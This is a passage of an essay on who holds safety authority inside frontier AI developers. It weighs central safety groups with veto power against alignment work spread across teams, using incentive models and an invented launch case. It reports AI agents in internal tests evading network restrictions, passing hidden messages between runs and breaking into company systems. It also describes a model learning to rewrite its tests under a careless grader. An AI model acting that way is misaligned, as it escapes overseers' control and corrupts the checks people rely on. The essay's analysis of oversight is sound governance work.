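# Central safety oversight inside a frontier AI developer and the authority of a single alignment team

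## Who does safety work inside an AI developer, and what authority they can hold

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each employs people to keep its models from doing serious harm, and each has had to decide how much authority to give them. A safety group might only do research, or it might also take part in the meetings where managers plan a release. It might even be able to delay a product that everyone else in the company wants to ship.

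The dispute over who should do safety work inside an AI developer became public in May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and moved the work into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The team had researched how to control AI systems more capable than people. The law professor Peter Salib criticized the move in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), while the policy writer Dean Ball suspected, in his Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, that it was healthy.

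There are three positions on who should do safety work and what authority they should hold. The first would give a central safety group authority over the whole company and everything it builds. The second would make alignment (getting AI models to pursue what their developers and users intend) part of every team's job, and its supporters warn against making everyone else answer to a single team or its leader. The third combines the two by keeping central rules and a central power to stop work, while members of the research and product teams do much of the safety work.

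### From the start of training to release

Building a frontier model takes months. In pre-training, engineers train a neural network on an enormous amount of text and other data until it predicts that data well. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Throughout, engineers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model that testers can examine. Once a version looks good enough, the company's staff start using it, often to write code for the next one. Outside testers may get access around this time. The company then decides whether to release the model and, after release, monitors what customers do with it.

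An AI developer can decline to start a training run for safety reasons, or stop one halfway. It can also keep a finished model from its own staff, sell it only to customers it has checked, or withdraw it later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

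Nine also addressed when to test, though the triggers vary. Anthropic's policy at the time required a fuller assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model. Naver, a South Korean internet company, planned quarterly checks, and earlier ones if performance had grown sixfold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of nine developers, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having since weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

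In August 2026, OpenAI staff were testing Astra, then an unreleased model, and the results were strong enough that they could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Under the company's rules, that means, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Within a day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and no customer had used Astra at that point. Neither announcement named the person or committee that ordered the pauses.

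Internal use is the stage that outsiders most easily overlook. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment, when many teams already had the model for normal work. The version tested can also differ from the version released. Google DeepMind reported very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the two. A safety group whose remit begins at the launch meeting will therefore miss much of what it might want to decide. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, starts earlier and continues after release. Companies that sign it run lighter tests at chosen points throughout the model's life, and a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

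### The people behind the phrase "safety team"

A company usually has several safety teams that do quite different jobs, though journalists and critics often write of its "safety team" as if it were one department.

Alignment researchers produce findings and training methods. They might study how to supervise a model with more knowledge than its supervisors, or how to work out what happens inside a neural network (interpretability). It can take years for any of this work to reach a product.

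Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are closer to inspectors. They test whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a hardened network by itself. In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI (2023) gave this job to the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, kept a scorecard of risks and reported upwards each month. Preparedness could call on four separate teams: Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research.

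The people who build safeguards turn the evaluators' findings into training that teaches a model to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring that catches abusive accounts. Policy staff work on the company's own rules and on those that governments are writing. These roles overlap. For example, the platform safety teams that OpenAI (2025) described write the usage policies, watch the models in production, take action against violators, and pass what they learn back to the teams upstream.

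An internal review committee reads and judges other people's reports, and a board committee sits above management. Neither does any of this testing or building. At OpenAI, the internal committee is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), with members from across the company, and the board committee is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees major releases.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their technical safety teams, and their answers varied widely. OpenAI listed Safety Systems and Alignment under separate leaders, with several subteams and projects. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and a "frontier red team" (which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses), among others. Meta listed one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has a Safety Center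 of ten or more technical staff who work on immediate product safety.

Treating these groups as one has already confused the argument about Superalignment. Ball's Hyperdimensional essay compared the team to safety departments that act as internal watchdogs and end up at odds with the engineers. A reader objected in a comment that Superalignment was a research project, and that OpenAI had a separate trust and safety team closer to the watchdog Ball had in mind. Ball had half conceded this in the essay by acknowledging that the team did core research. The reader's distinction seems right, and it should trouble people on both sides, because a company can close a research group without losing an inspector and may have nobody who can inspect a launch even if it keeps a large research group.

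### Four kinds of authority

The most modest kind of authority is the freedom to set one's own research agenda. It places little burden on the rest of the company, because nobody else has to change their plans.

Advisory authority is the right to be consulted and make recommendations while someone else decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the SAG has this kind of authority. It makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can do so without one. The SAG's advice can still influence decisions because OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, so a leader who overrules the group has to consider that colleagues may find out.

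Stopping power is the right to delay or block training, internal use or release until certain conditions are met, and its scope varies widely. Since the summer of 2026, an automated monitor at OpenAI has watched training runs and tests in which its stronger models use tools. When the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is real stopping power, but it covers only one workload and researchers share it. Blocking the launch of a flagship product would take much broader authority. A written condition for halting is not enough to create stopping power, because some person or body has to apply it. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment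 independently of the executives.

Authority over resources tends to get less attention than it deserves. Under the European Commission's code, the people responsible for managing risk should get staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power is expensive, and whatever safety work uses is unavailable for anything else. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A team can be free to choose its own research and still lack the resources to do it. Fortune (2024) reported that the Superalignment team had this complaint about computing power.

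All of this describes formal authority, the official right to decide. Real authority is actual influence over the decision, and it depends heavily on information. A committee that can veto any launch but sees only a two-page summary from the team that wants to launch will have little influence over the decision. An evaluator with no vote may settle the question before the committee meets if everyone at the company trusts the evaluator's test results.

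### Responsible and accountable

Management writers separate two words that ordinary speech runs together. The responsible person does the work. The accountable person answers for the result.

An evaluator who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen is responsible for that test. If the company releases the model and something goes badly wrong, the executive who approved the release is accountable for it, while the evaluator may not have known the launch date. The chief executive is accountable for every model the company ships, though she probably hasn't tested any of them herself.

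The European Commission's code divides these roles in detail, although it calls them all "responsibility". A board committee oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run the business that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own that risk. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk process, including the assessments, and must not also run research or product. An audit function tells the board whether the arrangement is adequate. Ownership here is close to accountability, so the people who build the models answer for the product, even though the risk officer's staff do much of the safety work.

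Problems arise when accountability and authority are held by different people. A head of alignment who is accountable for how the models behave, but can neither delay a launch nor get enough computing power, will be blamed for other people's decisions. A group that can block launches without being accountable for the consequences of delay has an incentive to block too many of them.

### One release, two safety groups

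Larkfield, an invented company, is training a model called Heron and plans to release it on 1 October. In July the evaluators give a checkpoint twenty difficult hacking tasks, and it completes three. By early September, after reinforcement learning, the model completes nine. Larkfield's policy requires extra safeguards once a model completes eight. The safeguards team is building a monitor to catch customers who use Heron for hacking, and needs until mid-November to finish. Larkfield's engineers have been using Heron for their own coding since August. A competitor released a similar model last week.

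The evaluators write a report on what Heron can do, and the safeguards team writes one on the protections. Larkfield's central safety group reviews both reports and judges how much risk remains. (OpenAI's review uses similar reports.) The group concludes that Larkfield should release Heron to vetted customers in October and make everyone else wait for the monitor.

In one version of Larkfield, the group has advisory authority. Its head sends the recommendation to the chief executive, who reads it carefully, asks the head of product what a six-week delay would cost, and decides to accept the remaining risk. The half-finished monitor goes live alongside some human reviewers, and Heron goes on general sale on 1 October. The group has done its job, its memo is on file, and nobody has broken a rule.

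In the other version of Larkfield, the group can stop a release. The reports and the conclusion are the same, but general release cannot go ahead until the monitor works. The chief executive objects without success, then moves eight engineers from product work to the monitor. They finish it in four weeks instead of six, and Heron goes on general sale at the end of October.

The two companies act differently only because the safety group wanted to wait and the chief executive did not. If both had wanted to launch, or both had wanted to wait, the kind of authority the group held would have made no difference. If the group had been content and the chief executive nervous, she could have held Heron back in either company. The power to stop a launch matters when only the group wants to wait, because it changes who has to persuade whom. In the first Larkfield the safety group had to convince the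 chief executive, while in the second she had to convince the group or meet its condition, which is why the engineers moved. Product managers who know that the group can block them would also have good reason to talk to it in July.

Whether the delay was worth it depends on how dangerous Heron is when outsiders can use it, which neither company knows in September. If its score of nine out of twenty on the tasks reflects a real ability to break into hospitals, the second Larkfield has spared people a month of attacks. If the tasks were a poor guide, it has lost a month of sales, and its customers have gone without a useful tool or bought the competitor's.

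Both groups would have failed on some problems. If the danger was that Heron might misbehave on Larkfield's own network, the review came weeks too late, unless the group's remit covered internal use. If the evaluators had received the September version only three days before their report was due, they might have got it to complete five tasks rather than nine, and neither group would have objected. And if the chief executive can replace the head of the safety group on the afternoon of the veto, the second Larkfield may also launch on 1 October.

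## The case for a central safety group with authority over the whole company

Supporters of a central safety group want it to have the power to stop at least the most dangerous steps. They want a company like the second Larkfield, except that the chief executive could not replace the head of the group on the afternoon of a veto.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case in *Who Can Say No?*. In their view, someone who can only warn, audit or recommend has no control. Control requires an identifiable person who can spot a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, and who must answer for failing to do so. They would put a team inside each AI developer with an employee's access and funding the developer does not control. The team could stop the developer from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a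 model above a set capability level, or letting AI agents work outside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). An outsider would hold this stopping power under a contract, so the team would have company-wide reach without being an ordinary department.

Others wanted to give the power to existing staff. After OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, Akash, a writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the head of the Preparedness team should have a veto over developing and deploying models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly worried in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the structure contained no veto points.

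The case rests on four arguments, about incentives, total risk, deadlines and accountability.

### Launches are easy to reward

A product manager finds out within weeks whether a launch succeeded, but she may never know whether two extra weeks of testing prevented an accident. Her boss therefore has plenty of evidence about launches and hardly any about prevented accidents when he decides whom to promote.

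In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what employees do in this position. They cite the worry that teachers whose pay depends on test scores will neglect creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

A small version of their model fits on a page. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield puts effort t1 into shipping and t2 into safety. The company rewards her at a rate of b1 for each unit of shipping and b2 for each unit of safety. The rewards could be cash, shares or a better chance of promotion. Effort costs her (t1 + t2)²/2, so she tires equally fast at either job, and each unit costs her more than the one before. She chooses t1 and t2 to make

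b1·t1 + b2·t2 − (t1 + t2)²/2

as large as possible.

Let b1 be 10 and b2 be 4. At any level of total effort, moving one unit from safety to shipping earns her 6 more and leaves her cost unchanged, so she moves all of it and t2 is 0. She keeps shipping until the next unit would cost her the 10 that it earns, which happens at t1 = 10. Her reward is then 100 and her cost is 50.

If b2 falls to 0, she still does ten units of shipping and no safety work, so Larkfield's reward for safety was having no effect. A rate of 9 would have had no effect either. At exactly 10 she is willing to divide her time however her manager asks, and above 10 she stops shipping.

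Larkfield could instead give the two jobs to two people. The one who ships responds only to b1 and does ten units. The safety specialist responds only to b2, and works until the next unit would cost 4, which gives four units of safety. For a staff of two, the results are:

| Arrangement | Shipping | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Both people do both jobs, b1 = 10, b2 = 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Both people do both jobs, b1 = 10, b2 = 0 | 20 | 0 |
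| One ships at b1 = 10, the other does safety at b2 = 4 | 10 | 4 |

Separating the two jobs reduces Larkfield's shipping by ten units and increases its safety by four. Whether that is a good trade depends on how valuable the safety is, but if both people did both jobs, no safety rate below 10 would produce any safety.

If Larkfield can measure safety work only roughly, raising b2 to 10 would make the engineer's income depend on luck, and she would want compensation for that risk. In the model, the cost of the risk grows with the square of the bonus rate, so going from 4 to 10 makes it more than six times as large. In a more general version of the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that an employer should put the tasks that are hardest to measure in one job and the easiest in another, with weaker bonuses for whoever has the hard-to-measure job. They also prove that two people should never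 share responsibility for one task, because both would then bear the risk of it being measured badly.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions that the engineer can freely swap one kind of work for the other and, in the small version, that she gets nothing from safety work except the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that workers enjoy a certain amount of work for its own sake and, on a flat salary, will divide it however the employer prefers. A different remedy, then, might be to stop rewarding launches. If neglecting the unmeasured task would make the whole job worthless, the best contract in their model has no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time. An AI developer could try dropping launch rewards, though employees who own shares would still gain if a launch raised the share price. And if safety work makes shipping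 easier, perhaps because finding out why a model misbehaves also shows how to improve it, rewards for shipping will encourage some safety work too.

The model fails when safety depends on how someone does the shipping work. Suppose the Larkfield engineer is writing the grader that scores Heron's coding attempts during reinforcement learning. If the engineer rushes, the grader only checks whether the tests pass, and Heron may learn to rewrite the tests. A careful grader takes two more days, which Larkfield cannot hand to a specialist because they are part of writing the grader. The specialist's four units of testing might catch the problem later, but the engineer is still rewarded for speed and not for care. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a worker on piece rates may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed, and that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to sort tasks.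 The argument therefore works well for dangerous-capability tests, audits and monitoring, which separate people can do, but much less well for the many small choices that go into training a model.

### Two advocates instead of one investigator

Separate jobs may also bring out more information. Dewatripont and Tirole explained in *Advocates* (1999) why an organization might want two partisans rather than one neutral investigator, as a court has a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. Beniers, Dur and Swank restated and extended the argument in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003).

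Suppose Larkfield's chief executive can release Heron to everyone, sell it only to vetted customers, or hold it back entirely. She will sell it to vetted customers unless she hears a good reason to release it more widely or to hold it back. She wants someone to look for reasons on both sides, but she cannot observe how hard he looks, so she can only reward him according to the decision she makes.

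A single investigator who has found a strong reason for general release has no incentive to look for a reason against it. If he found one, the two reasons would cancel out and Larkfield would take the middle course, as if he had found nothing. The chief executive could reward him for the middle course too, but then he could collect the money without looking. Having two advocates solves this problem. The head of product gains if Heron goes on general sale, and the head of safety gains if Larkfield holds it back, so each has a reason to search.

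Beniers and colleagues show that once the head of product has found her evidence, the head of safety can at best pull the decision back to the middle, so he will stop looking unless he is also rewarded for that result. Having the advocates take turns costs less in rewards, because the chief executive can base the second advocate's reward on what the first one found, but it makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. A safety review that begins after the product team has made its case follows this order, and a company in a hurry will usually choose the less thorough search.

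Unlike people at real companies, the advocates in that model cannot hide evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies advisers who can. In its model, an adviser whose opinion differs more from the decision-maker's has more reason to investigate but discloses less of what she finds. A head of safety who is convinced that Heron is dangerous will probably search harder than a neutral reviewer would, but may also leave some reassuring results out of the memo. The head of product has the same temptation, so the chief executive should want both sets of raw results.

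### Someone has to add up the risks

A company can take too much risk even when every team judges its own risk correctly, because a team that looks only at its own product won't see how the risks combine. Say Larkfield has twenty teams, and each accepts a 1% chance per year of causing a serious incident. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If all twenty products use the same model and would fail through the same flaw, the chance stays at 1%, but all twenty would fail at once.

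Changes that could each be fine alone can also be risky together. For example, one team might give a model internet access during tests while another cuts back monitoring to save computing power.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that engineers had meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May, but OpenAI understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The episode fits the argument that someone must see all the evidence together, because a few odd connections can look minor on their own. It is weaker evidence for giving a central group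 more authority, since OpenAI already had a central safety committee in May and still took two months to recognize what the traffic meant.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) recommends that AI developers keep track of total risk as other hazardous industries already do, through a central risk function. This function tracks risks, challenges managers' decisions, and prepares information for senior management and the board. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* asked OpenAI for numerical estimates to make the aggregate risk clearer, even if the range was as wide as 0.1% to 1%.

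Few developers have written anything like this into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and three other companies scored 25% for mentioning a related role without much detail. Most of the policies also didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more in practice.

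But seeing the total requires information, not a veto. Campos and colleagues, like the European Commission's code, leave risk decisions to senior managers rather than the chief risk officer. Authority is needed when the total is too high, because one of the twenty teams then has to wait and none will volunteer. Somebody above the teams has to choose, and that could be the chief executive. This argument supports a central ledger and a decision-maker above the teams, but it doesn't show that a safety group should be able to overrule the chief executive.

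### Advice gives way to deadlines

The people deciding whether to launch can easily estimate the cost of a six-week delay, and they bear it themselves, while the harm from launching too early is uncertain and falls mostly on people outside the company. A safety group that can only advise has to overcome that imbalance at every launch.

Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with a rocket launch, where the controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch, without the person who says it having to persuade anyone. They also point to stock exchanges, which decide in advance how far prices must move before trading halts, so that nobody has to set the limit during a panic.

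A safety group's power to stop work can matter even if the group never uses it. Drawing on research about regulation, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a warning has little force when everyone knows no order will follow. They would therefore pay more attention to how many decisions change after a challenge than to how often the group stops something.

Influence that depends on goodwill can also shrink without anyone changing a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalizing people who were mainly concerned with safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, made a related complaint when he resigned. Salib argues that the team and the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it were meant to show the company's commitment, and that closing the team so soon showed the commitment had gone. Outsiders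 can at least see when a dedicated group is closed, whereas no one would announce that forty teams had each cut their safety work by a tenth.

Mowshowitz writes that, in theory, if one party makes decisions and another can overrule them, the second party is really the one deciding. Supporters of a veto therefore have to show both that the chief executive decides badly and that the safety group would decide well. A reader of Akash's post objected that a veto also changes who gets the job. A chief executive who will be subject to the veto may appoint somebody agreeable, whereas she might have given an advisory post to someone sharper and more independent. The adviser could be more useful if they spotted a problem that the veto-holder would miss. This objection seems right, so supporters should care as much about who makes the appointment as about the veto.

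### A name on the decision

When safety is everyone's job, each person can assume that a colleague has checked. A central group has a head, so directors, regulators and worried employees know whom to ask.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to start a written record of every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would include who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or reverse the decision. Someone would add the outcome later. The record would also include the name of any leader who overrode a warning, but the names of the people who gave the warning would stay confidential so that junior staff could object without damaging their careers.

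Outsiders have sometimes had trouble finding out who led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela no longer led the Preparedness team, and that a spokesperson said its work was now spread across several teams. OpenAI did not publicly announce his departure from the role or its earlier decision to move his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, to other work.

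The usefulness of a named owner depends on how people judge her. If the head of safety can lose her job over accidents but not over needless delays, the multitask problem returns, with accidents now the part that everyone can measure. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the result to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging a decision by what people knew at the time and whether they answered warnings in writing, which would protect someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

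Their record would name whoever made the decision, and at most companies that is an executive. So this argument supports naming the person who approves a decision at least as strongly as it supports giving a safety officer the power to block it.

### A veto without the facts

A central group may learn most of what it knows about a model from the people who want to release it, which is a harder problem for the whole position.

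*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem. A subordinate looks into several possible projects and proposes one. His superior can also investigate, and she can overrule him. If she learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves his proposal, because on average it is better than nothing and any guess of her own could be worse. She always holds the formal authority, but he has the real authority when she doesn't know the facts.

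Here the safety group is the superior and the launch team is the subordinate. E is the probability that the group finds out the facts for itself, and e is the probability that the team does. The team gets its way when it knows the facts and the group does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the team gets its way 72% of the time, even though the group has the formal power to veto every launch. The group's own judgment settles 20% of cases, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to propose anything.

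Overload lowers E, the probability that the superior is informed about a decision. A group with 400 working hours a week can give four launches a hundred hours each, or forty launches ten hours each. Aghion and Tirole find that in their model the best number of subordinates always leaves the superior overloaded, because a boss who is too busy to interfere encourages people to take initiative. That may be fine for ordinary business, but in a safety group overload makes approval routine. For example, a memo arrives on Thursday for a Monday launch, and the reviewer signs it because the last thirty memos raised no problems.

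Late involvement has much the same effect. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to approve it. A safety group that waits for the launch team's report is in the same position.

A veto can even reduce what the safety group learns. In the model, the subordinate can share early information that makes it easier for his superior to investigate. If their goals are close, he benefits from a well-informed boss. If their goals are far apart, the information mostly helps her overrule him, so he withholds it, though he would have shared it with someone who couldn't overrule him. Similarly, Larkfield's product managers have good reason to talk to the safety group in July if they expect to satisfy it, but to say as little as possible if they expect a refusal. This is probably the best argument for leaving safety staff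 as advisers.

### Access, evaluators and a line to the board

Supporters can answer much of this by changing where the group gets its facts, most simply by giving it the right to read training logs and test results without asking the launch team. Access makes investigation easier, which raises E. If E goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the launch team gets its way in 36% of cases instead of 72%. But the launch team's behavior would probably change too. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates who expect their superior to overrule them more often put less effort into investigating, so the launch team might do less safety thinking of its own.

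Access rights can also weaken if, as Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, the exceptions in an access agreement grow until they cover the important parts.

The group could also have its own evaluators, with enough computing power to test the model themselves. At Larkfield, they could have been testing each new checkpoint of Heron since July instead of reading someone else's account of it in September. A launch team could then no longer shape the group's view just by choosing what to put in a report. Having its own evaluators is expensive and does not make the group fully independent, since the engineers who trained Heron will often know best how to get it to perform.

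The best reply to the concern about overload is to make the veto narrow. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who earns a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Under the three powers that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the group would not have to review most product decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have each company publish, in advance, the checks it must complete before its next major step. If a reviewer has not finished, the company waits, so a backlog causes delay rather than automatic approval. They expect companies to game the rule, for example by defining the checks so narrowly that serious doubts fall outside them.

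When a safety group reports directly to the board, its findings reach the decision-makers without passing through the chief executive. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes this for models that a company uses internally. A team of technical and governance staff would write the report, and a separate, independent board would make the final decision. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, told Fortune (2025) that his committee can request delays to releases until certain mitigations are in place. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit company's. He can observe all of the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. This access prevents the for-profit board from withholding that information from him, but it doesn't help if management has withheld information from the board.

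*AI Behind Closed Doors* cautions that an oversight board's power also depends on who else can overrule or disband it, and gives OpenAI's former board as the example. That board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He soon returned, and three of its safety-focused members left the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can fire a safety supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They borrow a standard from NASA, which gives the people who check its most critical software separate managers and a separate budget. A head of safety who reports to the board, but whose staff and computing power still depend on the chief executive, would meet only part of that standard.

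## The case for making alignment everyone's responsibility

Many of the choices that make a model safe or dangerous never reach a safety review. Larkfield's head of safety could not read every grader that engineers write for Heron's training, and would probably hear about a bad one only after Heron had learned from it. People who want alignment to be part of every team's job would make engineers responsible for the behavior their graders reward, and give them the time to get the graders right.

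### Ball's argument against relying on a separate unit

Ball made the case in his Hyperdimensional essay in May 2024, days after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. He argued that organizations doing high-stakes engineering are generally safer if they don't rely solely on a separate safety team.

Ball argues that an internal safety unit and the engineers it regulates come to see each other as "us vs. them". They work together less, and engineers and managers who want results start to discount the unit's warnings, including the correct ones. The unit is also far from much of the system and has too many objectives to follow, so it concentrates on regulations and employees' conduct and loses sight of some risks. Ball finds these patterns in the two Space Shuttle disasters, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, though he says all four had other causes too.

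Aghion and Tirole found that a veto can make subordinates withhold information, which gives some support to the "us vs. them" step in the argument. But engineers would have less reason to withhold information from a separate team that only advises, so the finding is a stronger argument against a veto than against having a separate team.

Ball's example from AI is Google's Gemini, which he thinks the company turned into a political caricature in the name of safety and ethics. He doesn't show that a separate safety unit was to blame, and a product team could have made the same mistake.

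He also points out that OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team, because making AI smarter is part of the whole company's purpose. If alignment matters as much, one team is not enough. This is a good argument against leaving alignment to one team, but a weaker one against having such a team at all. AI developers have teams for pre-training, reinforcement learning and data, so specific people are responsible for capabilities even though the whole company works on them. Everyone works on capabilities partly because their promotions and the value of their shares depend on it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, telling an engineer that safety is also her job would not change what she does if shipping products still paid her more.

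Ball also makes a political argument in the essay. People want different things from AI, and what one person asks of a model may hurt someone else. Ball thinks it absurd to expect one team in one company to settle such conflicts. That seems right about choosing what a model should do, but it has little bearing on Heron rewriting its tests, because neither Larkfield nor its customers want that.

Ball concedes that "some centralized safety oversight is essential". He doesn't say what the overseers would do or whether they could stop a launch, so readers could accept nearly everything in his essay and still want a central group with a veto. He objects to companies that treat having a safety team as enough, and to team leaders who think the whole company should answer to them.

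### Research that serves both purposes

Ball doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between safety research and capabilities research, which aims to make models able to do more. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer and scores new answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to write answers that score highly. Researchers developed the method for safety and alignment, but it became the key to making ChatGPT useful to ordinary people.

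Safety work and product work overlap because raters combine their judgments into a single score. A rater comparing two answers about household chemicals has to weigh accuracy, clarity and danger together. Whoever writes the rater's instructions is setting safety policy, even if they think of themselves as improving the product. A safety team that saw only the finished model would be too late to influence those instructions.

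The history of the method is less helpful to Ball. Researchers from the safety groups at OpenAI and DeepMind published much of the early work in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. If their employers had put them in product teams, they might never have done that work, because there was no chatbot to improve.

The reader who objected that Superalignment was a research project, not a watchdog, made a similar point. The reader agreed that companies should normally combine safety with core engineering to make the main product safe. But Superalignment was doing concentrated research on how to align and interpret powerful models, much as Anthropic has interpretability researchers who work separately from the team that builds Claude.

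This objection weakens much of Ball's case against that particular team, because engineers resent people who can get in their way, and a research project mostly can't. A separate research group risks having its findings go unused, because the people who train the models had no part in them. Moving researchers into product teams reduces that risk, but it also changes what they work on. If the team has a launch in October, a researcher's manager will ask for work that helps with the launch, and research on supervising systems more capable than people won't. So research that may take years probably needs its own group, while work on the current model belongs with the people training it.

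### Dekker on safety bureaucracy

Ball quotes Sidney Dekker, a professor at Griffith University in Australia who studies accidents and human error. Dekker complains that safety departments preoccupied with counting violations and incidents take an ethical responsibility away from the people doing the work, who must instead answer to people who don't do it.

Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, explains that when safety becomes bureaucratic, specialists in a hierarchy write formal rules for everyone else. The further these specialists are from the work, the less their rules may reflect the real risks. They also write emergency plans that nobody tests. Managers measure safety by the absence of incidents, so employees learn to leave incidents unreported or reclassify them. In 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, BP warned that it had "too many risk processes" and could not manage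 them effectively.

Dekker cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991 that found a correlation of −0.82 between reported incidents and deaths, so fewer reports went with more deaths. He suggests that bosses at workplaces with few reports may not have wanted bad news. That is plausible, but the correlation can't show that safety paperwork caused the underreporting. He also cites a study of construction that rated safety plans, record-keeping and emergency planning the least worthwhile measures, and he concludes that they make no real difference. But that study used the Delphi method, which pools expert opinion, so it doesn't show how many accidents the measures prevented.

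In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (2015), Dekker and Pitzer describe industries where the number of minor injuries has stopped falling and large fatal accidents sometimes come as a surprise. Small incidents may be a poor guide to disasters. Dekker argues that disasters in very safe industries tend to follow a slow drift in normal work that nobody would think to report.

An AI developer could easily repeat the pattern. Larkfield requires extra safeguards once a model completes eight hacking tasks, so a team that wants to launch has a strong incentive to stop at seven rather than try a prompt that might produce an eighth. The company would then have a score below the limit without knowing any more about what Heron can do.

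Dekker also argues, in an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, that accountability may not help an organization learn if the person demanding it knows nothing about the messy details of the job. The same may be true when an evaluator who has never trained a model holds the engineers who trained Heron accountable.

Dekker does not oppose rules or specialists. In *The bureaucratization of safety*, Dekker (2014) credits bureaucracy with reducing harm and making work more standard and transparent. In *Employees*, he asks for a balance between rules from above and safety that workers manage themselves. He also warns that experts can mistake a run of successes for proof of safety.

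His argument only partly transfers to AI. The workers in many of his cases are in danger, and have seen accidents or know people who have. An engineer at an AI developer is in no more danger from a cyberattack by Heron than anyone else, may own shares that rise when it ships, and has never seen the catastrophe that the safety staff worry about. She knows more about how Heron works than the safety staff do, but she has less reason to act on what she knows than a worker on an oil rig does.

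### Musk and xAI

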